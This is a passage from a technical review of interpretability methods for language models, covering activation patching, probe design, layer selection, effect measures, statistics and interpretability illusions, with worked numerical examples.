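This example uses invented numbers for two pairs of words, with three subwords per word. Each number is a subword's projection on the probe's weights, $w \cdot h_j$. With $b = 0$, the probe outputs "yes" when the average of a word's three projections is above zero.

| | Subword 1 | Subword 2 | Subword 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, source | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.20 |
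| Pair A, target | 0.1 | 0.3 | −2.0 | −0.53 |
| Pair A, target after the patch | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.13 |
| Pair B, source | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| Pair B, target | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −0.53 |
| Pair B, target after the patch | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.33 |

Before the patch, the pooled probe gives both pairs the same scores, 1.20 for the source and −0.53 for the target. In pair A, the patch moves the score by 5.0/3, or 1.67, which is 96% of the difference between the source and target scores, and the probe's prediction flips. In pair B, the patch moves the score by only 0.6/3, or 0.20, which is 12% of the difference, and the prediction stays the same.

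If neither patch changes the model's output, the result for pair A is evidence that the model doesn't use the probed information, provided the patch was made at a suitable layer, because the patch transferred nearly all of the difference the probe measures between the two words. We can conclude little from pair B, because most of that difference was in the first two subwords, which the patch left unchanged, and later positions may have read it from there.

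A successful patch in pair B would need care as well, because the output could change through something that the probe barely registers.

Words like those in pair B could occur when the early subwords already convey the meaning, as "attack" does in "attacked". They should be more common in the early layers, before the last subword's representation includes information from the rest of the word. It is unclear how common they are, because the comparisons above report accuracies and not projections for each subword.

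The same problem arises with attention pooling. Suppose the trained weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 in both runs. The target in pair B then scores −0.16, and the same patch raises it to 0.32, so the probe's answer flips even though the model hasn't changed. Whether the answer flips therefore depends partly on the pooling rule, which the experimenter chooses. In a real experiment the patch would also change the weights, since they depend on the states, so the simple formula for $\Delta s$ would no longer hold.

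### Matching the probe to the patch

There are several ways to make the probe and the patch match. Researchers have used most of them for other purposes, but none of the studies above tested whether they solve this problem, so the benefits described here are inferred.

Scoring each subword separately is the option that takes the least work, and it would distinguish pair A from pair B. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) already computes its mean-pooled scores token by token and uses them to draw heat maps. A linear probe needs no further training for this.

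However, a probe trained on averages may not read single states well. In a related case, Sadeghi and Becker trained a direction on last tokens, applied it to every token and kept the highest score, and AUROC fell by between 0.043 and 0.101. A probe trained on averages might, for instance, give last subwords high scores whatever the word means. Comparing the source and target at the same subword removes any such constant offset, which is why $C$ uses differences and not raw scores.

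A second probe, trained only on last subwords, avoids this mismatch. Patching the last subword changes its score by the full difference at that position, not by $1/k$ of it. This probe requires another round of training and controls, and it may be less accurate than the pooled probe. It also tests for information at one position rather than anywhere in the word. If the pooled probe succeeds and the second probe fails, a patch on the last subword is the wrong test of what the pooled probe found.

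An experimenter can keep the original probe by patching all of a word's subwords. This requires the source word and the word being patched to have the same number of subwords, $k$. The patch then replaces all $k$ terms in the average, so the pooled score at that layer becomes exactly the source word's. As before, such a patch doesn't show which subword mattered.

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, show that requiring exact alignment can exclude many examples. They studied whether models infer a drug's type from its ending by comparing names such as "dimicillin", a made-up drug with the real ending "-cillin", with names whose ending is also made up. They started with 653 real drugs and ten sets of variants for each, but kept only the 168 sets in which token counts were equal and the model's answers to the real name and the fully made-up one clearly differed.

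Mo and colleagues patched one position at a time. In Meditron3, a medical model, patching the last subword raised the probability of the answer that fits the ending by up to 0.176. Patching the second-to-last subword raised it by up to 0.086, the middle ones by 0.023 and the first by 0.004. The names differ only in their ending, so a small effect at the start is expected. The effect at the second-to-last subword is about half as large as at the last, which suggests that patching only the last subword can miss some of the information the model uses. But the two effects may overlap, because the last subword's position also receives information from the one before it.

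Another option is to analyse single-token words separately. With $k = 1$ the average is the state itself, so the patch replaces everything the probe reads. If patching works for these words but not for split ones, the pooling mismatch is one possible explanation. Another is word frequency, since split words tend to be rarer and the model may process rare words differently. Results for single-token words also can't replace results for the split words the experimenter set out to study.

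Finally, the experimenter can apply the pooled probe again after the patch and report $C$ next to the effect on the output. Earlier work has also used probes to check interventions. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) uses separate validation probes to test whether an intervention has fully changed the intended property and left other properties alone. Li and Subramani added a direction to the state of a word like "jumped" and checked whether their classifier then labeled it as an "-ing" form.

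Rerunning the probe takes almost no extra computation, but it measures only how much of the probed difference the patch transferred. When the output does not change, a high $C$ is evidence that the model does not use what the probe reads at that layer. If $C$ is low instead, the patch barely tested the probe's finding, and the experimenter should patch more of the word before drawing a conclusion.

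## Choosing the layer and measuring the effect

A patch that covers the right subwords can still have no effect if it is applied in a layer that is too early or too late, so the size of an effect means little unless we know the layer.

### When a word stops mattering

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, patched activations from "The cold dog was" into "The hot dog was" in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Phi-2 continues the source sentence with "shivering in the snow". Tuomi added up the probabilities of food words directly after "was" and also let the model continue the patched sentence.

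| Patched word | Layer | What the continuation describes | Probability of a food word |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | spicy food | 0.16 |
| hot | 2 | food that is still too hot | 0.13 |
| dog | 2 | a panting animal | 0.00 |
| dog | 8 | something that appeals to children | 0.02 |
| dog | 20 | spicy food | 0.13 |
| was | 2 | food that costs more than a hamburger | 0.16 |
| was | 12 | food going into an oven | 0.06 |
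| was | 20 | a shivering animal | 0.00 |

"Dog" is the same token in both prompts, so patching its state can have an effect only because attention has copied information about "hot" or "cold" into it. This has happened by layer 2. By layer 20 the information has moved to "was", much as information about the rhyme moved to the line break in Gemma-3-27B.

Tuomi concludes that patching "hot" never matters, but the printed results include "hot" only at layer 2. Replacing "hot" with "cold" before the first layer is the same as typing the other prompt, so the food reading would disappear. Patching "hot" therefore does matter, but only in the earliest layers.

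In Tuomi's account, the MLP in layer 4 recognises the compound at "dog" and an attention head in layer 5 carries that information to "was". But patching "dog" at layer 8, after that head has read it, still cuts the food probability from 0.16 to 0.02, so later attention must read "dog" as well.

The state at "dog" still holds the food information after the model has stopped using it there. Tuomi subtracted the cold-dog state from the hot-dog state at "dog" and looked up which vocabulary tokens the difference points to. The tokens included "flavor" at layer 20 and "vendor" at layer 28. A probe could therefore succeed at layer 20, where a patch has almost no effect, even though the model used the information at "dog" in earlier layers. These patches cover one pair of prompts in one model, so the layer numbers won't carry over to other words.

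Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, found the same kind of shift in three language models, including OLMo-2-13B. Their source prompt was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the target had "actor" in place of "linguist". Patching the subject of the first sentence changed the answer in early layers, and patching the final token changed it in late layers. Both results follow from the design, because the subjects are different words and the model answers at the final token, so the finding is the depth at which the shift happens.

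*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) measured that depth in Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses among options. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token from which the model computes the option's score. Laya's attention runs in both directions, so a marker can attend to the name that follows it. For the target run, the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, then copied in states from the run with the original names. The table gives the normalised effects for the question types they used to select components.

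| States copied | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name tokens | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A probe could identify an option's name from its marker with at least 90% accuracy from layer 0, the first layer. But patching the markers before layer 13 did almost nothing, because the markers receive information from the names again in layers 13 to 16. So a layer where a probe does well is not always a good layer to patch. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) chooses its main patching layer based on where the probe is most accurate. A null result at such a layer is hard to interpret without results for other layers.

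Testing two layers may not be enough either. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanges states between a model and its fine-tuned version. It first patched two layers, found that this can miss a contribution confined to other layers, and repeated the experiment at 12 layers between 2 and 32. Exchanging the states of the text the model had read had no effect from layer 14 onwards.

The layer can also determine what a patch transfers. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". One of their source prompts swapped the two answers but kept a number above 5, so the condition was still true but the correct answer was "cat". They patched the state at the last position into the target prompt, which used the original rule. At layer 22, none of the answers changed to "cat", because the state carried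 "true" and the target's rule turned that into "dog". At layer 23, 99% changed, because the state now carried the answer word. Patching only at layer 23 would not have shown that the position held the condition one layer earlier.

Patching both the word and the output position at every layer shows which layers a patch at the word can work in. For a word split into several tokens, those layers come only after detokenization.

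### Patches at the output position

A patch at the output position after the last layer always gives the source's output. A patch a few layers earlier is nearly guaranteed to do the same if attention in the remaining layers adds little to that position.

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) shows that the last position can hold everything needed for the answer as early as layer 17 of 32. Llama-3-8B received prompts such as "Calculate: 123+456 =" and had to answer with a single token. Patching the last position never produced the source prompt's sum up to layer 16, and always did from layer 17 onwards. Patching all the other positions gave the reverse pattern. Removing attention from layers 18 to 32 left accuracy at 99.9% or more, but removing it from layer 17 as well reduced accuracy to about zero. Attention in layer 17 therefore completes the transfer to the last position. After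 that, patching the last position at any layer will produce the source's sum, so the perfect scores in layers 17 to 32 should be counted as one finding rather than 16.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies instructions to avoid a word, also finds the largest effects in the last layers. When the model had followed the instruction, copying in the state from a run without it changed the word's probability by less than 0.01 through layer 17, but raised it by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27, the last layer. The 0.38 is just the difference between the two unpatched runs, so the results for layers 20 to 26 are more informative. At those layers, the same patch lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15 when the model had not followed the instruction.

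The ambiguous-word experiment by Scott and colleagues has the same limitation, since they patched the ambiguous word and apparently measured the prediction at the same position. They argue that late states determine the output even though the states for the two meanings are closer together than in middle layers (in GPT-2 Small, the average cosine distance fell from 0.215 to 0.167). This is correct, but late states at the output position would determine the output however similar they were, so the patches add little support.

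Some of their late-layer results are informative. In Qwen2.5-32B, the late group begins 15 layers before the end, so its average overlap of 0.95 suggests that the word has received nearly all the relevant context by then. Reading the prediction one or more words later would make the test stricter, because a late patch at the ambiguous word would no longer be guaranteed to affect that prediction.

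### Five measures on one example

Suppose the target is "The local bank holds", the source is "The steep bank holds", and the experimenter patches "bank". The numbers below are invented, and all words other than "water" and "money" are treated as a single token to keep the arithmetic short. The logit difference between "water" and "money" is the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities. The last column gives the score of a probe that reads the riverside meaning at "holds", a few layers after the patch.

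| Run | "water" | "money" | Other | Logit difference | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 3.40 | 2.0 |
| Target | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.38 | −3.40 | −2.0 |
| Partial patch | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.41 | −0.2 |
| Disruptive patch | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.69 | 2.6 |
| Unused patch | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.39 | −2.96 | 1.8 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another across the whole vocabulary:

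$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Zhang and Nanda measure how much a patch reduces the divergence from the source's output. Dividing by the divergence before the patch puts this on the usual scale:

$$E_{\text{KL}} = 1 - \frac{D(P_{\text{source}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}})}{D(P_{\text{source}} \,\|\, P_{\text{target}})}$$

The measures disagree about all three patches:

| Measure | Partial | Disruptive | Unused |
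|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Probability of "water" | 0.31 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| "Water" now above "money" (flip) | no | yes | no |
| KL divergence | 0.75 | −0.58 | 0.13 |
| Probe at "holds" | 0.45 | 1.15 | 0.95 |

The disruptive patch leaves "water" and "money" with 0.3% of the probability between them. The logit difference depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it wrongly ranks this patch above the partial one, as does the flip measure. The probability of "water" reveals the problem, but it can miss an effect that lowers it, because a probability near zero can hardly fall further. For example, GPT-2 Small has two attention heads that lower the score of the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced words, probability detected only one, while logit difference and KL divergence detected both.

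KL divergence gives the partial patch a score of 0.75, even though "money" is still the more likely answer. It is also affected by changes in any other token's probability, so a patch can score well by transferring something unrelated to the word's meaning.

The probe's reading of 0.95 for the unused patch shows that the meaning reached "holds", but the output barely changed. Applying the probe at a later position can therefore show where information went, but not that the model used it. The disruptive patch scores 1.15 on the probe because a linear probe gives a score to any state, even one far from its training data.

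To avoid counting disruption as a flip, Thavarasa and Sukumar count a flip only if the two possible answers together have a probability of at least 0.30. The disruptive patch in the example fails this test. In their experiment, patching in a random vector of matched size produced flips in only about 2% of cases once they applied the rule. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so it helps to report the share of patches it excludes. If that share is large, the intervention is mostly disrupting the model.

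### Small denominators

Scott and colleagues also used a ratio of two divergences:

$$\frac{D(P_{\text{patched}} \,\|\, P_{\text{target}})}{D(P_{\text{patched}} \,\|\, P_{\text{source}})}$$

The ratio grows without limit as the patched output approaches the source's. In the example, a patch that gave "water" 0.58 and "money" 0.02 would score about 2,200. With "water" at 0.59, the score would be about 9,000. The ratio therefore exaggerates the difference between layers for homonyms in GPT-2 Small, where the medians are 22 to 25 in middle layers and 820 to 1,033 in late layers. It also doesn't measure disruption, since the disruptive patch scores 1.00 and the partial patch only 0.53.

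*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) divides the drop in the probability of the target's original answer by the probability that remains after patching. A fall from 0.90 to 0.05 gives a score of 17, and a fall to 0.01 would give 89. The score measures movement away from the original answer, so a patch that destroys the output can get a very high score.

The normalised effect can be misleadingly large when the source and target outputs are close, because it divides by the gap between them. Suppose one pair has a gap of 6 in logit difference and the patch moves the output 3 towards the source. Another pair has a gap of only 0.2, and the patch moves the output 0.6 in the wrong direction. The normalised effects are 0.5 and −3, which average −1.25. Dividing the total movement by the total gap gives 2.4/6.2, or 0.39, which describes the data better. Another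 solution is to require a minimum gap, chosen before looking at any patched run.

Values below 0 or above 1 can also indicate a programming error. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found an average effect of about 1 at every layer of StableLM-2 1.6B, and 1.38 on control items. The paper attributes this to an invalid patch in the code for that model. A score above 1 can occur without an error, but an effect of about 1 at every layer is suspicious unless the patched position is the only one where the texts differ and is also where the model answers.

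### Answers of several tokens

The probability of food words can also be low when the model is clearly describing food. In the hot-dog experiment, the unpatched prompt scored only 0.16 because Phi-2 continued it with "too spicy for the child", and "too" is not a food word.

With numbers, the first token may not distinguish the answers at all. If the source's answer is 35, the target's is 30 and the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, both answers begin with "3". Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, avoid this by scoring whole answers. They studied how two models that process images and text read values from bar charts. For an answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$ and an input $x$, the score is

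$$S_x(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

They computed each term by supplying the preceding answer tokens, regardless of what the model would have written. The output $y$ is then the score of the source's answer minus the score of the target's, and the normalised effect is calculated as before. Longer answers tend to have lower scores, but this bias is present in all three runs and largely cancels in the normalised effect. It doesn't cancel in a count of flips, where the shorter answer has an advantage.

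Niu and colleagues checked that no gap between the runs was smaller than 0.000001. This prevents division by zero but would allow a gap of 0.01, which is small enough to produce extreme values. They also kept only examples that both models answered correctly in both versions, which probably removed most of the small gaps.

### Choosing layers on separate data

Choosing the layer with the largest measured effect and then reporting that measurement exaggerates the effect. Suppose a patch does nothing at any of 30 layers, and each layer's average effect has a standard error of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 30 averages will be about 0.2. Neighbouring layers have similar errors, which usually makes the exaggeration smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

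The solution is to choose the layer on one set of pairs and measure the effect on another. Niu and colleagues did this when testing how prompt tokens contribute to reading a chart's legend, using 100 questions to choose layers and 400 to measure the effect. No chart appeared in both sets, which matters because several questions can be about the same chart.

Khan and colleagues split their data by question type, selecting components on questions about departments and topics and testing them on questions about hardware failures and sentiment. Patching the markers at layer 16 had an effect of 0.90 on the department and topic questions. On the hardware and sentiment questions, the effect was 0.70 at the same layer and passed 0.9 only at layer 19. A single random split would not have revealed this difference. They had also predicted that Laya would read the names in the first third of the network,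 but it read them in the middle.

A rule fixed in advance can still lead to a poor choice of layer if many layers perform equally well. Thavarasa and Sukumar selected the layer at which changing the condition flipped the most answers. In Qwen3-8B, the rate was at least 95% over a range of layers, so one or two items determined the choice. For the Tamil prompts, the rule led to layer 25, where a second flip rate was 0.57, below the required 0.60, though it would have passed at layer 23. They kept the original verdict and explained the cause, which is better than changing the rule afterwards. Choosing the middle of that range would be less sensitive to single items.

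### Many tests and few pairs

A search over 32 layers and 7 positions involves 224 tests. If the patch had no effect anywhere, about 11 of them would still be significant at the 5% level. Some tests can be dropped because the design fixes their result, such as those at positions before the texts first differ. The Bonferroni correction then divides the significance level by the number of remaining tests, but it is too strict when neighbouring layers give similar results.

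A sign-flip test accounts for these similarities. For each matched pair, the experimenter randomly either keeps the signs of all the pair's effects or reverses them all. The experimenter then averages over pairs and records the largest average in the grid. After several thousand repetitions, the 95th percentile of these maxima is the threshold for the real data. The test assumes that positive and negative values are equally likely when there is no real effect. Error bands around a layer curve usually don't include this correction. Niu and colleagues' bands are pointwise, so each covers its own layer 95% of the time, but together they cover the whole curve less often.

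As in the rhyme experiment, the number of independent cases is usually the number of matched pairs. If there are $N$ measurements, with $m$ from each pair and a correlation of $\rho$ between measurements from the same pair, the effective number is roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 40 pairs, 10 sampled continuations per pair and a within-pair correlation of 0.3, the 400 measurements estimate the mean effect about as precisely as 108 independent measurements would. Averaging within each pair and then resampling the pairs gives a confidence interval that accounts for this correlation.

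Scott and colleagues patched 74 homonym pairs at each of 28 layers in Llama-3.2-3B. Their test for this model treats the resulting values as independent, although each pair contributes 28 of them. This makes the reported p-values too small, but the rise from about 0.3 to 0.95 is large enough to hold up without that assumption.

Pairs that share a word, a sentence template or a rule may not be independent either. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), which tests whether placing trained vectors before a prompt changes a model's answers, shows how much such dependence can widen an interval. In one condition, 85.4% of answers changed. Resampling the six logical forms in the test gave an interval of 79.2% to 91.7%. Resampling both the forms and the eight trained vectors widened it to between 60.4% and 100%.

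To compare two patches on the same pairs, Thavarasa and Sukumar used McNemar's test, which counts only the items that flip under one patch but not the other. Their p-values are as low as $10^{-56}$, but the items in each test follow the same rule, so these values are not evidence about other rules. Their experiments with other conditions are better evidence that the effect generalizes. They tried two other numerical thresholds, membership in a set of numbers, and whether a letter is a vowel, and in each case the patch flipped every answer at the best layer.

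## Copying the whole state or only the probed direction

Most of the patches described so far replace a whole state, which copies every difference between the two runs at that position. If the answer changes, the later layers have used something in that state, but it may not be the property that the probe reads. A narrower test copies only the component along the probed direction.

### Replacing one component

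Let $h_s$ and $h_t$ be the source's and the target's states at the same layer and position, and let $w$ be the probe's weights. A direction-only patch replaces $h_t$ with

$$h' = h_t + \frac{w \cdot (h_s - h_t)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The patched state $h'$ has the same probe score as the source, but the part of it orthogonal to $w$ still comes from the target. Wong and colleagues used this patch in their multiple-choice study and note that it is the smallest change to the state that produces that score. A probe with several classes has several weight vectors, so the experimenter replaces the state's projection onto their span with the source's.

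Take a state with only two numbers, and let $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. The source state is (0, 5) and the target state is (1, −2), so their scores are 4 and −1. The patch moves the target by 5 units along $w$:

$$h' = (1, -2) + 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 2)$$

This state scores 4, like the source, but neither run produced it. Its effect depends on what the later layers read. Suppose they compute a weighted sum $r \cdot h$. With $\Delta = h_s - h_t$ and $w$ of length 1, the normalised effect is

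$$E = \frac{(w \cdot \Delta)(r \cdot w)}{r \cdot \Delta}$$

| What the later layers read | Target | Source | After the direction-only patch | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probed direction, $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ | −1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| The second number, $r = (0, 1)$ | −2 | 5 | 2 | 0.57 |
| A direction at right angles, $r = (-0.8, 0.6)$ | −2 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| The first number, $r = (1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 | 4 | −3 |

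A whole-state patch would have an effect of 1 in every row. The direction-only patch can miss the effect or reverse it. When the later layers read the first number, the direction-only patch raises that number from 1 to 4, although it is 0 in the source.

The outcome therefore depends on how the experimenter chose $w$. If $w$ is the difference between the average states of the two classes, and the later layers read the state linearly, a patch along $w$ has the same average effect as a whole-state patch for any $r$, because the average of $\Delta$ points along $w$. This equality is not guaranteed if $w$ is the weight vector of a trained classifier.

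### Whole states and single directions in multiple-choice questions

Wong and colleagues ran both patches at the line break after an answer option, using a probe for whether that option is correct. The table gives the normalised effects for options matched by letter. Matching by content hardly changes the probed component, as explained earlier, so we can learn little about the direction from it.

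| Model | What changes places | Probed direction | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | letters | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | contents | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | letters | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | contents | 0.38 | 0.91 |

In Qwen, patching one direction has between about 40% and 60% of the effect of patching the whole state. In Llama, it has nearly the full effect when the letters move, and four times the whole-state effect when the contents move. In that last case, the whole-state patch puts a state formed after "white" into a place where the text has a different colour. Wong and colleagues suggest that the copied state conflicts with its surroundings, while the direction-only patch leaves most of the local information intact. The whole-state effect is therefore not an upper limit on the effect of patching a single direction.

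They also trained a probe to predict which of four options wins. At the line break after the last option, this probe is highly accurate in middle layers, but patching its directions there has almost no effect. The effect rises sharply at the opening bracket just before the answer, where it exceeds 1.

Neither result settles what the model uses. The answer position can still attend to each option separately, so the line break may hold only one of several copies of the decision. At the bracket, the model is about to output a letter, and a probe trained to predict that letter will probably find the directions the model uses to compute the letters' scores. Wong and colleagues warn that a single direction may be too narrow if the model spreads its evaluation of an option across several directions.

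### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate two questions that a single patch tends to blur: whether a component's value is enough to produce a behaviour, and whether the behaviour depends on it. They pair an input $c_1$ that shows the behaviour with an input $c_0$ that doesn't. The component has the value $Z_1$ on the first and $Z_0$ on the second. Let $Y(c, z)$ be the strength of the behaviour on input $c$ when the experimenter sets the component to $z$. The natural difference between the inputs is

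$$\Delta_{\text{nat}} = \mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs. *Installation* copies the value from the input with the behaviour into the one without it, and *removal* does the reverse:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\right]}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}} \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_1, Z_0)\right]}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}}$$

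Both effects are normalised and calculated from averages so that pairs with a small gap can't dominate. Che and Li call $c_1$ the "target" in both cases, although it is the source in an installation. Their removal substitutes another natural value, whereas amnesic probing deletes the information.

The third test, *downstream rescue*, starts with an edit in an early layer that weakens the behaviour. The experimenter leaves this edit in place and restores the component to its natural value in a later layer. If $Y_U$ is the behaviour after the early edit and $Y_{U+R}$ the behaviour after the restoration, then

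$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y_{U+R} - Y_U\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y_U\right]}$$

A value of 1 means that restoring the component undoes all the damage, so the early edit acted through that component. Che and Li measure use as the larger of the removal and rescue scores.

Installation and removal tests can give different results even when the model uses the component. Suppose two components each hold 1 when the behaviour should occur and 0 otherwise. If a 1 in either component is enough to produce the behaviour, patching the first gives an installation score of 1 and a removal score of 0. If the behaviour requires a 1 in both, patching the first gives an installation score of 0 and a removal score of 1. An experimenter who ran only one test would therefore reach opposite conclusions in the two cases, although the component is equally important in both.

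### A feature that marks familiar names

Che and Li tested two published features of Gemma 2 2B. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's states as sums of a few directions from a list of thousands. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025) had found one feature that tends to be active at the last token of names the model can recall facts about, such as those of films or basketball players, and another that tends to be active for names it can't recall facts about.

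A feature has one vector for reading its value, $e$, and another for writing it, $d$. To copy a value $z_s$ over the target's value $z_t$, the experimenter sets

$$h' = h_t + \frac{z_s - z_t}{e \cdot d}\, d$$

With $e = d = w$, this is the formula for a probe's direction.

The most informative comparison uses 500 pairs of questions that name the same thing in two ways, such as "What genre is Battlefield Play4Free?" and "What genre is BFP4F?". Using the more common name raised the share of correct answers by 11.2 percentage points. Che and Li then kept the rare name in the prompt and copied information from the last token of the common name.

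| Change to the rare-name prompt | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Use the common name instead | +11.2 | 7.6 to 14.8 |
| Copy the whole state at the last token | +10.6 | 7.2 to 14.0 |
| Copy only the known-name feature | −0.2 | −2.0 to 1.6 |

Patching the whole state recovers almost the entire gain, so the layer and position were suitable, and the null result for the feature is convincing. Copying this feature's value does not reproduce the benefit of a familiar name, though the model may well represent familiarity in other ways.

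The improvement from copying the whole state is much less specific evidence that the model uses familiarity. The copied state also identifies the game, so the model may answer better only because the state makes it clearer which game the question is about, without familiarity playing any part.

The earlier evidence for the features came from steering, and Che and Li reproduced it. They added a large multiple of the unknown-name feature's direction, from the name's last token to the end of the prompt, and the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 33% to 79%. But this pushed the feature to about 118, while its highest natural value on 400 questions was 31.7.

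A second experiment changed the feature only at the name's last token. Setting it to 15.5, a high but natural value, raised the share from 37.0% to 38.5%, a change within the margin of error. Setting it to about 118 raised the share to 49.0%. A matched patch avoids such extreme values because it copies a value the feature had on a real input.

### Opposite results in two models

To find out whether the problem lay with the published features or with familiarity itself, Che and Li computed another direction, the difference between the average states for known and unknown names. They computed it at the name's last token in layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and paired each question about a known name with one about an unknown name. The behaviour they studied was declining to answer.

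| Component | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, average-difference direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gemma, average-difference direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Gemma, unknown-name feature | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |
| Gemma, known-name feature | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |
| Pythia, 147 features for grammatical number | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Llama declined to answer 120 of 400 questions about known names and 299 of 400 about unknown ones. Giving the known names the unknown names' value along the probed direction raised their count to 280, but removing that value from the unknown names lowered theirs only to 287. Adding the value therefore makes the model decline nearly as often as it does for unknown names, but removing it has little effect.

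Redundancy is at best part of the explanation. If several signals were each sufficient for the behaviour, that would explain both results, but restoring the direction after an early edit should then also bring the behaviour back. An edit in layer 12 reduced refusals from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction in layer 15 recovered only 13 of the lost 50.

Gemma shows the reverse pattern. Removing the direction cuts the difference between known and unknown names by more than half, while installing it reproduces only about a quarter of that difference. We would expect this if declining requires both the direction and something else. The missing part could be in other directions of the same state or in the name's earlier tokens, which the patch did not change. A whole-state patch on the same pairs would help distinguish these possibilities.

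The scores for Gemma's published features come from 148 pairs and are imprecise. Every interval includes zero, but the one for removing the known-name feature extends to 0.39. The experiment with common and rare names is better evidence that this feature contributes little.

The Pythia result is an example of a high score. The inputs are pairs such as "The nurse" and "The nurses", and $Y$ is the logit of the singular verb minus the logit of the plural one. $Y$ averaged 4.10 after singular nouns and −3.21 after plural ones. Giving the selected features their singular-noun values after a plural noun raised the average to 3.71, which is 95% of the way to the singular average. Che and Li tested nouns that had not been used to select the features, and random sets of features had little effect.

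However, this test was easier than the ones on names. It changed 147 features instead of one direction, and it did so after each of the model's six layers and at the noun, where the model predicts the verb. The result shows that these features capture nearly all of the relevant difference between the two states. It doesn't show that the noun's position matters, because patching the whole state there would score exactly 1 by design.

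With the same 147 features, the result also depends on how the values are written into the state. When each feature's own direction is added, the values the autoencoder reads from the new state are slightly off. Che and Li therefore tried a second method, which searches for a change to the state that makes the autoencoder read almost exactly the requested values. Its installation score was 0.80, compared with 0.95 for the first method, and its rescue score was 0.56, compared with 0.88. Both methods gave the right verb in about 99% of pairs, so a flip rate would have hidden the difference. Matching the feature values more closely can produce a state that suits the model less well, because later layers read the state itself rather than the autoencoder's output.

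### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

A direction-only patch can also succeed for a reason that has nothing to do with how the model normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with a network of three internal units. The network copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$$h = (x, 0, x) \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

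The first unit tracks the input but has no influence on the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second could influence the output but is always 0, so it is *dormant*. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Now patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. If the source input is 5 and the target input is 1, the states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and the patch works as follows:

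$$h' = (1, 0, 1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\, v = (3, 2, 1) \qquad y = 2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5$$

The output changes from 1 to 5, as if the patch had replaced the third unit, but that unit still holds 1. The patch used the difference in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one, which no ordinary input activates. Replacing the first two units completely gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1.

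Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small on the John-and-Mary task, which uses sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". Earlier research had shown that some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the name-copying heads use this signal to find the other name. The source and target sentences differ only in the order of "Mary and John", so the right answer is "Mary" in both. If a patch swaps the signal, the model should wrongly answer "John".

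Because both runs normally give the same answer, the normalised effect has a denominator near zero. Makelov and colleagues instead report the percentage of the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" that disappears. A value above 100% means the model prefers "John" on average.

They found their directions with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. They applied it to the last position in layer 8, once in the residual stream and once inside the MLP. The layer compresses the MLP's 3,072 internal values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the MLP's internal dimensions have no effect on the output.

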